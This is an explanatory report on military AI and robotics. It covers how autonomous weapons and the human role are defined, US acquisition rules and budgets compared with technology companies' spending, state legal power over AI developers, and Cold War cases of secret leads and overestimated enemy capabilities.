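# Military use of advanced AI and robotics: capability gaps, secrecy and the risk of an arms race

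## What military AI is and what is claimed about it

Military AI is software that uses machine learning or automated reasoning for military tasks, from paperwork to the choice of targets. The Pentagon, the US defence department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, defines AI more broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Its branches had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. The review's examples include automatic target recognition and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

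### Four kinds of system

The least dramatic kind of military AI is the office or analysis tool. For example, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study of how federal agencies buy AI, reports that the Air Force backed the development of a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Decision-support systems go further, sorting information or recommending actions for a person who makes the decision. One example is the Pentagon's Maven, begun in 2017, which picks out objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity.

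Uncrewed vehicles that people steer form another group, and operating one can still take several people. A first-person-view drone, for example, is a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. In Ukraine, a single strike by one takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The team includes the pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

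An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The category is older than modern machine learning. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters, arguably met this definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

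Most military AI in American use today helps people process data. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes narrow applications for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and finds that drones still need considerable attention from their pilots. These applications are distinct from the general-purpose systems that the public knows, the most capable of which at a given time are called frontier models. Nearly all frontier models come from private developers, meaning companies that build AI or robots, whether or not they sell to armed forces.

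The four groups partly overlap because a weapon's group depends in part on the orders its users follow. Anduril, a Californian arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can fly a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it as a weapon that an operator supervises, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that an operator must approve each attack. The same aircraft could change groups overnight if a commander changed the procedure, and outside observers would see no difference in the hardware.

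### How much a person decides

Three phrases describe the human role in an attack. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, as when a pilot picks a target and a guided missile homes in on it. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's terms "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous".

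The Pentagon's formal definition of an autonomous weapon system covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes supervised weapons that an operator could override. The primer reserves "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for weapons that operate with the human out of the loop. Two people can therefore cite Washington documents and disagree about whether a supervised weapon counts. The wider definition seems more useful, because an operator's override has no effect if it comes too late.

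The term "in the loop" is also imprecise. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is doubtful that a person selected those targets, and equally unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

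American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often claim that it does. The governing Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard covers decisions about how, when and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. An older CSIS analysis, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy at the time. Officials still use the phrase, and in June 2026 one told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which includes that remark, also quotes a new targeting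 doctrine that describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor, an arrangement known as "on the loop".

These definitions may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update does not appear to have been published yet.

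### From requirement to fielding

A military system usually begins as a requirement, a statement of what a service needs it to do. Research follows, then a contract with a manufacturer. The system then goes through test and evaluation, which checks whether it works safely and as intended and continues after it enters service. Lawyers examine whether the weapon and its planned use comply with the law of war. Units then receive the system and train with it. When it is updated, parts of it go through the same steps again.

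GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A faster route aims to deliver in five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with technology that was not ready. Nine programmes that entered with several immature technologies made little progress in maturing them. Programmes that skip this work at the start may only face the delay later.

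The Department of Defense directive sets extra requirements for autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before units receive it. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get its operator's input before continuing. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review.

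Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming fire are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need. The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, mines or any software that is not itself a weapon.

Commercial software shortens the early part of this path because the developer has already paid for the research. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a Stanford figure that GAO cites in its study of AI purchases. Sometimes a vendor offers a feature before anyone has stated a requirement for it. Contracting can also be faster. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed four leading AI companies using "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules, with a ceiling of $200 million each.

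A buyer who uses off-the-shelf products gives up control over the terms. GAO describes a non-military case in which disaster-relief officials used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then could not require the vendor to test its product after the award. An armed force that buys off the shelf gives up the same control. It also has to watch for "model drift", the decline in a model's reliability over time.

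The later stages, including legal and safety reviews, are harder to shorten without defeating their purpose, though the Pentagon is trying. A September 2026 memo, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, calls for lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It also forbids a second safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Under another plan, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, robotics companies would work directly with military units, and results in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which products are scaled up.

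Commercial models enter military use mostly as office tools and decision support, which the directive on autonomous weapons does not cover. CSIS proposes to close this gap by treating software as a weapon in its own right if it can select targets and direct force without an operator.

### Races, fears and gaps

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up or improve weapons unusually fast, each in response to the other. It can grow out of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a war. It can also start with a state that plans to attack. The cause matters for policy because reassurance may calm a frightened rival but embolden an aggressive one.

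*Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report that ran in The Indian Express, gives what looks like a recent example of this pattern of action and reaction. In September 2025 China paraded drones that could fly beside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was behind and pressed American companies to speed up. By March 2026 Anduril was producing similar aircraft, three months ahead of schedule. Rivalry may explain why the programme sped up but not why it began, because a factory that was ahead of schedule may well have been under way before the parade.

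Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, rejects the term "arms race". He told the newspaper that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that nobody speaks of an electricity arms race. If he is right, armed forces would be adopting AI at roughly this pace even without a rival, as they adopted computers. His argument is stronger for chatbots and logistics software than for drones that have no civilian use.

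People arguing about who is ahead often use "capability gap" to mean different things. It can mean a difference between what a state and a company can do. Jack Shanahan, the general who helped create Maven, told the Times that no military laboratory could have produced results in less than a couple of years, which is why the Pentagon went to Silicon Valley. It can mean a difference between what two states can do, as in the worry about Chinese drones. It can also mean the difference between what a maker or government says a system does and what it does in use.

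The last gap makes the other two harder to judge. Officials drew a conclusion about China's lead from a parade, which showed airframes but not whether the software worked. Just Security warns that contractors will choose whatever terms win contracts. Even careful analysts use terms inconsistently. CSIS states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U coming closest, but some pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements cannot both be true if "autonomous" means the same thing in each.

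### Three claims and how to test them

A common claim is that armed forces command more resources than private developers. Total spending is a poor test of this because the available figures measure different things. The Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapon programmes, but that covers ships, aircraft and missiles over many years. Corporate investment in AI came to just over $250 billion in 2024 alone. Evidence for the claim would be an armed force that outspends the leading companies on computing power, researchers and data for AI, or one that trains its own frontier model. Evidence against it would be an armed force that has to rent its models and could not replace them if the seller stopped supplying them.

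The claim that secrecy lets armed forces build leads that outsiders cannot see is harder to test, because its supporters can read an absence of evidence as a sign of good security. But if it is true, declassified files should contain programmes that were years ahead of anything public, and wars should sometimes reveal systems that informed outsiders had thought impossible. A large hidden AI effort should also leave traces in purchases of chips and electricity and in the hiring of specialists. The claim is weaker if secret programmes, once declassified, prove to have matched or trailed commercial work. Shanahan's remark is a small piece of evidence against the claim, though it concerns the military laboratories of 2017 and one kind of problem.

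Another claim is that competition between states makes developers faster and less careful. Some officials come close to embracing that trade-off. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said in January 2026, the month of its "AI-first" strategy, that military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend.) KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers the speech and a GAO survey of officials from ten AI projects. Officials from four of the projects said that their project's requirements were not in line with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

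That evidence is suggestive but does not establish the claim. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the figures do not show why the gaps exist. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts, so understaffing could be a large part of the reason. Supporting the claim would require finding developers who dropped or shortened a check because of a rival and would otherwise have kept it. It would count against the claim if developers kept their checks under strong competition, or if work was equally careless in fields with no rival.

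Advocates of speed can accept all of this and still argue that caution also endangers soldiers, who may face weapons they cannot counter if an enemy learns faster. CSIS argues that Russia gains experience from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States cannot match it by deliberating. Steckler warns that a major war would leave no time to redesign doctrine, training and supply. He would still keep testing, because soldiers will not use a system they distrust. On that view, thorough testing can speed adoption, and the question is which checks are worth the time they take.

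No single kind of evidence can settle the three claims, and each kind has different weaknesses, so this report considers each kind separately. A budget shows what a government meant to buy, but little about whether it worked. Declassified records can reveal a real secret lead, but only an old one, and only if somebody chose to release the file. War tests equipment more realistically than anything else, but both sides have reasons to exaggerate. An accident investigation can trace one failure step by step without showing how common such failures are. The reasoning in formal models is exact, but their assumptions are open to dispute. Past arms races are real cases, but they involved other weapons. Experiments, war games and surveys let researchers vary one thing at a time, but the participants know that nobody will die. Policy documents and agreements record promises, but don't show whether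 they were kept. Agreement between a budget, a battlefield and an accident report is worth more than agreement among ten budget documents, which may all share one flaw.

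## Whether armed forces have more resources than private developers

For much of the Cold War, the US government outspent private industry on new technology. In 1960 it funded 65 percent of the country's research and development, and business funded 33 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021). Defence accounted for 81 percent of the federal money, or a little over half of all research and development in the country. American defence research made up 36 percent of the world total.

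By 2019 the federal share had fallen to 21 percent and defence's part of that to 49 percent, so defence paid for about a tenth of American research. Federal research spending more than doubled after inflation over those six decades, but business spending grew to more than 15 times its 1960 level. Some of the fall in the defence share comes from bookkeeping, because the official figures since fiscal 2017 leave out certain late-stage development work, but the growth of business research accounts for far more of it.

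The newest official estimates are in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science. They show business providing about 75 percent of U.S. R&D funding in 2024 and the federal government about 19 percent. *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the old arrangement, in which federally funded research led and companies followed. These totals cover everything from medicines to car engines, so they are only a rough guide to who has more to spend on AI.

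### The 2027 request beside company spending

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office it set up in 2025 to find, test and integrate uncrewed systems. Of this, $53.6 billion is for an initiative called Drone Dominance. The office received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

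The 240-fold increase overstates the growth in the Pentagon's drone spending because other parts of the department were already buying drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that officials sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment in fiscal 2026, a total of $16.5 billion. For 2027, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems to the $53.6 billion, making about $74 billion. If the categories match from year to year, the total request would grow to about four and a half times its 2026 level.

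Company spending is much larger. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in calendar 2026 and had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Capital spending pays for long-lived assets, which for these companies increasingly means data centres and the chips inside them. The $53.6 billion drone request equals about 7 percent of the expected full-year total, and the four companies would spend that much in 24 days at their third-quarter pace. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone expected to spend more than $50 billion in the last three months of the year.

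The comparison is rough. Not all of the companies' capital spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter, and even that division serves many customers who only want ordinary storage and computing. But capital spending also leaves out researchers' salaries and most of what developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend, since they rent much of their computing power. The Pentagon describes its $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment. Spread over four years, it would come to about $13 billion a year, or less than 2 percent of what the four companies are investing in 2026.

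The 2027 military budget request includes $756.8 billion for research and procurement of all kinds, slightly more than the four companies' capital spending. But that money also has to pay for aircraft ($102 billion), ships and other maritime systems ($87 billion) and much else. An armed force could outspend the companies on AI only by giving up a large part of its conventional equipment. No government appears close to doing that, though one Pentagon official has talked about doing so on a small scale.

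### What the $53.6 billion would buy

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks the drone request into five parts.

| Part | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial signal | $16.9 billion | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, submersibles and ground vehicles |
| Counter-uncrewed systems | $14.4 billion | Defences against drones, including protection for more than 250 sites |
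| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased supply sites, container platforms and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and interfaces that let machines operate together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Personnel, exercises, system integration and upkeep |

Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is mainly for software. The other 92 percent goes to vehicles, defences, supply and people. The description of the autonomy work covers control layers, interfaces and testing against real equipment, which is useful engineering but not the kind of research that produces a frontier model.

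The Pentagon requested the office's money as research and development funding, so it counts towards a research request of $343.7 billion. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained the choice to reporters at an April briefing, which Breaking Defense covered in *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. He said research money can also buy equipment, though usually not a large lot of one thing, and argued that because drones change within weeks, it makes no sense to settle on one design and buy it forever. His reasoning is sensible, but budgeting this way means that a defence research budget can grow enormously without paying for much more research.

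In the same overview, the Pentagon requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which is closer to what AI companies do than the drones are. The money would cover government-owned computing centres, some contractor-owned capacity, and small containerised computers for use near the front. The plan includes a "strategic training core", which suggests that the Pentagon wants to train its own large models. Another $2.4 billion would go to "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret, and $500 million to projects such as automated intelligence reports and maintenance.

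This is the best budgetary evidence for the claim, but the sums are still modest compared with the companies' spending. The $46.0 billion is less than Google invested in the third quarter alone. With the drones and the smaller AI lines, the package comes to $102.5 billion, about a seventh of the four companies' 2026 capital spending. The exact size of the AI part is also unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" at $29.5 billion without explaining how it relates to the $46.0 billion. The lower figure may be a subset that counts only research and procurement.

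The justification for the request is better evidence of present resources than the sum is. In it, the Pentagon describes its existing AI hardware as disconnected clusters of processors that different offices bought as they needed them, and calls this arrangement inefficient and financially unsustainable. Departments asking for money have a reason to make their current position look bad, but an armed force with a large computing lead would be unlikely to describe itself this way.

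### Requested, appropriated and spent

All these figures are requests, and headlines about requests can describe money that Congress never approves. The US Congress authorises programmes in a defence policy act and provides the money in a separate appropriations act. The Pentagon "obligates" money when it commits itself to pay, usually by signing a contract, and spends it when the payment goes out.

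The drone money was uncertain from the start because most of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a majority party pass a budget bill without the opposition's votes. Of the $54.6 billion, the Pentagon put only $1.0 billion in its regular budget and requested the remaining $53.6 billion through reconciliation. The $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure was in the same $350 billion reconciliation request. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, said the Pentagon used reconciliation because the money is more flexible in its timing and suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology. Breaking Defense warned in the same April report that the midterm elections made future reconciliation bills unlikely.

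By early September the House had passed a policy bill that would authorise the small part, $1.0 billion, and a Senate committee and House appropriators had backed the same amount, but none of these measures had become law. The Senate committee's version would also limit the office's funds until the Pentagon submitted reports that earlier laws required.

In July, House Republican leaders indicated that a reconciliation bill would probably be closer to $87 billion than $350 billion, according to AP's *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats* cites a person familiar with their planning who expected them to approve only about $1 trillion in total. In early December, Trump insisted that the full $1.5 trillion "cannot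 be cut!" (Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*). But on 5 December his budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that a large reconciliation bill was probably a dead end and spoke of finding "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

Some of the money may still come through a $1.07 trillion defence bill that Senate appropriators have released. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* proposes nearly $92 billion above the regular request for priorities that include drones, counter-drone technology, munitions, ships and missile defence. Drones are unlikely to get most of it. Defense Daily reported in late November that the House and Senate had not agreed on total spending and that temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December.

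The Pentagon also has a fallback within its own budget. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that it would trade conventional weapons for cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed. Rivaling the companies would require a larger shift of this kind. Even the smaller trade would be difficult, because Congress would have to agree to cuts in aircraft, ships or vehicles built in members' own districts.

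The Pentagon is slow to spend even the money that Congress has enacted. In 2025 an earlier reconciliation law gave defence about $150 billion, available until September 2029. Almost a year later the Pentagon had obligated only half of it, which the Senate committee said was slower than for ordinary appropriations. By comparison, the four companies spent $210 billion in a single quarter. Defense One (2026) obtained the spending plan for the $150 billion and found large portions of it classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much was for AI.

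### Was October's "$50 billion" new money?

In October 2026 Hegseth told the annual meeting of the Association of the US Army that the Pentagon was seeking about $50 billion in reconciliation funds for autonomous systems. Executive Gov, summarising a Defense News report, says this sum is outside the fiscal 2027 request, then describes $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance as part of that request. A reader could easily add the two figures and conclude that the Pentagon wanted more than $100 billion for drones.

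The budget documents suggest that Hegseth's figure and the $53.6 billion are the same money, so they should not be added together. The Pentagon's overview and the Congressional Research Service both place the $53.6 billion inside the $350 billion reconciliation request. Hegseth's figure has the same purpose and funding route, and both Hegseth in October and Hurst in April presented the money as a one-time increase. Neither document has the separate entry that a second request of nearly equal size would need. "Outside the request" most likely meant outside the regular annual budget.

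### What the Pentagon pays frontier developers

The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have ceilings totaling $800 million, though actual payments could be much lower. Even the full $800 million would cover only about eight hours of the four large technology companies' third-quarter capital spending. The terms of Anthropic's agreement were later disputed.

This affects bargaining power as well as capability. In 1960 a company working on advanced electronics had good reason to build what the armed forces wanted, because they paid for so much of the research. A frontier developer now earns its money mainly from businesses and consumers. The Pentagon is a small customer, though it can still be an attractive one for prestige or for access to other government work. It gets models that cost far more to develop than it paid, but it has less influence over how they are developed.

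The claim that armed forces have more resources than private developers is false for the United States if judged by who pays for frontier models. The Pentagon buys access to models that companies built with money from other sources. The proposed training core might change that, but its funding is part of the same pending reconciliation request as the funding for drones.

### How much China spends

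Figures for China are much less certain. Its published defence budget leaves out several kinds of military spending, including some research. The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on Chinese military power estimated that actual spending was 40 to 90 percent above the announced figure, or roughly $330 billion to $450 billion. The $120 billion difference between the low and high estimates is more than twice the whole American drone request, and could include a very large AI programme or none.

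A better method is to count contracts. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related contracts among the purchasing records that the Chinese military published in 2020. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment. This figure is best treated as a minimum, since public notices would omit the most sensitive purchases. The data are also six years old and predate much of the military interest in large language models.

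The limited evidence suggests that companies lead on spending in China too. In February 2025 the technology company Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. That averages more than ten times the 2020 estimate of yearly military spending. The comparison is loose, because the dates differ and Alibaba's figure is a promise, not money already spent. The line between state and company is also less clear in China, where the government can direct private firms more freely, so the military may not need a large AI budget of its own.

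### What states have that companies lack

The claim that armed forces have more resources is stronger for some resources other than money, such as data. Armed forces hold data that nobody can buy on the open market, including recordings from combat missions, radar signatures of enemy aircraft and satellite images labelled by trained analysts. A company can train a general model on the public internet, but it won't find data there showing what a particular camouflaged missile launcher looks like in infrared. For narrow military tasks, a smaller model trained on the right data may well outperform a frontier model trained without it.

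However, combat data mostly belong to whoever is fighting, which for drones has largely meant Ukraine and Russia. When Whitney explained why the Pentagon needed drones, he pointed to drone-on-drone fighting in Ukraine. Companies can also gain battlefield experience. Vector, a Utah start-up that makes a jet-powered strike drone, says it draws on teams working alongside soldiers and on observation of battlefields including Ukraine. An army can also own combat data and fail to learn from them. The Senate committee complained that the US armed forces had been slow to incorporate lessons from modern battlefields into training and doctrine, even after they had fought in 2026 themselves.

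Companies find it harder to make up for a lack of secret intelligence. Developers see it only if the government grants them access, and software that uses it has to run on protected networks. Controlling this intelligence gives the state an advantage in building useful applications, though not necessarily the underlying models. The need for protected networks also makes the Pentagon's scattered computing clusters a more serious weakness, because the Pentagon can't move its most sensitive work to just any commercial data centre with spare capacity.

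Armed forces also have test ranges, which matter a great deal for weapons development. A start-up cannot fire live munitions or jam satellite navigation in a populated area to test its drone, whereas armed forces have the land, airspace and legal permission to do both. Executive Gov reports that the US Army plans to give developers more time on its ranges and direct contact with soldiers there. Sharing the ranges reduces the Army's advantage, but the Army presumably wants the resulting weapons more than exclusive use of the ranges.

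States don't have to make a profit either. They can pay for years for things with almost no civilian buyers, such as defences against drone swarms. The AI companies are under pressure to make a profit. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion, and three of the four had negative cash flow in the latest quarter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $500 billion in market value in one day after disappointing results. If investors lose patience, company spending could fall quickly relative to military budgets.

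Armed forces do not currently have more resources than private developers. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to invest a total of about $1 trillion in 2027. Governments do not need to make a profit, but they depend on politics, which can constrain them just as much. In October, Amazon's chief executive could tell investors that the company was able to fund its plan, but the Pentagon could not give the same assurance about its drones. An election a few days later made the Pentagon's position worse.

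The state's greatest advantage is legal power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. An executive order the same month called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

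Governments have legal power over developers that developers do not have over governments. A developer can decline a contract, but it cannot order the Pentagon to switch off a system for three weeks. This power might make the spending gap less important than it looks, especially in a war, when a government could demand computing time or technical help instead of paying the market price. The claim that armed forces have more resources is strongest when it counts what the state can command as well as what the armed forces own.

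This power has limits, because stopping a release is much easier than producing a model. The June order kept two models from customers for 19 days, but it did not give the armed forces the staff or know-how to build the next one. Heavy use of such powers could also drive away the investors and researchers on whom the state depends for future models. The request for early access is some evidence that the government has no better model in secret, since 30 days' access to a company's model would be less useful if it had one. But a government may want to inspect a new model for security reasons however good its own models are.

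## What secrecy hides and how outsiders estimate it

A government with no secret frontier model could still be hiding some other advance in military AI. During the Cold War, outsiders took years to match some secret discoveries. In two false alarms from the same period, American officials credited the Soviet Union with bombers and missiles that did not exist.

### Two real leads in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing keys was a constant problem for armed forces. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, wrote an internal paper proving that people could exchange enciphered messages without sharing a key first. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he traces the idea to a wartime Bell Telephone report on a scheme in which the person receiving a call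 adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so that an eavesdropper cannot make out the speech even though the callers share no secret.

His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number M, raises it to the power N, and keeps the remainder after dividing by N (C = M^N mod N). Someone who knows P and Q can reverse this step quickly, but an eavesdropper would first have to work them out from N, which takes impractically long if N is large.

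Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the same idea publicly in June 1976, and three researchers at MIT described a version of Cocks's method, now called RSA, in April 1977. GCHQ was therefore ahead by almost six and a half years on the idea and almost three and a half on the first workable method. The agency did not reveal its work until 1997, according to *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a tribute from the US National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart. The tribute credits the 1973 method to Ellis, but Ellis himself credits Cocks, so even official accounts of secret work need checking.

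Britain seems to have gained little from its lead. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but did not see its significance. Soldiers mostly talk to people in their own chain of command, so digital signatures and secure messages between strangers did not occur to anyone at GCHQ. Schneier also writes that GCHQ did not see the discovery as a solution to key management, which is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, since Ellis started from that problem. Still, the first military device to use the technique, an American secure telephone, did not appear until the 1980s, long after academics had developed the field.

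The other lead began inside IBM, which in the early 1970s designed a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, reveals that the design team, to which he belonged, knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers. An attacker has the target machine encipher pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes in the key by an operation that cancels out when the attacker compares the two messages in a pair, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. Some differences then appear more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs the attacker can use them to work out the key.

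IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist differential cryptanalysis and, after discussions with the NSA, did not explain how. If IBM had published the design criteria, it would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage. The technique did not appear in print until 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew it. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, give the period of secrecy as 18 years, apparently counting until Coppersmith disclosed what the IBM team had known. Coppersmith does not say when the NSA first learned of the technique, so the agency's lead could have been longer.

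These cases show that secrecy can protect a real lead for years, but they may not be typical. Ellis explains that agencies normally release such secrets only once they have nothing more to gain from keeping them. The public therefore hears mainly about leads that no longer matter, and more valuable ones may still be secret.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In 1955 the Soviet air force showed its new heavy bomber, the Bison, at an air display in Moscow. It probably had only ten of them. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten apparently flew round the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers believed there were at least 20. Since some of any air force's planes are always out of service, 20 in the air implied up to 40 in all.

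CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 400 Bison and 300 Bear heavy bombers by mid-1959. It estimated that only about 75 were in service at the start of 1956. The analysts warned that their evidence was incomplete and that they could not be confident in the forecast. They had filled the gaps by assuming that Soviet leaders would want a large bomber force. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

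Good evidence about Soviet bombers arrived quickly but took time to have an effect. American U-2 planes flew over the Soviet Union five times in the summer of 1956. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that their photographs disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers. But the CIA could not use the photographs in public without exposing the flights, so the argument continued. The 1957 estimate still forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. The 1958 estimate cut that to 100 to 200, according to a White House comparison, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

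By then US officials were worrying about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that ICBMs were in mass production. In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) note that a CIA paper from that June accepted his claim as fact. They compare the forecast the agencies approved in February 1960 with the numbers analysts later established.

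| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies disagreed about how to interpret the missing evidence. In August 1960 they still could not positively identify a single operational launch site, according to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a declassified estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Air Force nonetheless favoured a forecast of 700 launchers by mid-1963, while the director of the CIA favoured 400 and the Army and Navy favoured 200. The Army's intelligence chief argued in a footnote that the failure to find sites was also evidence, and that dismissing it would produce overestimates. He was right, although even the forecast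 of 200 was more than double the true figure.

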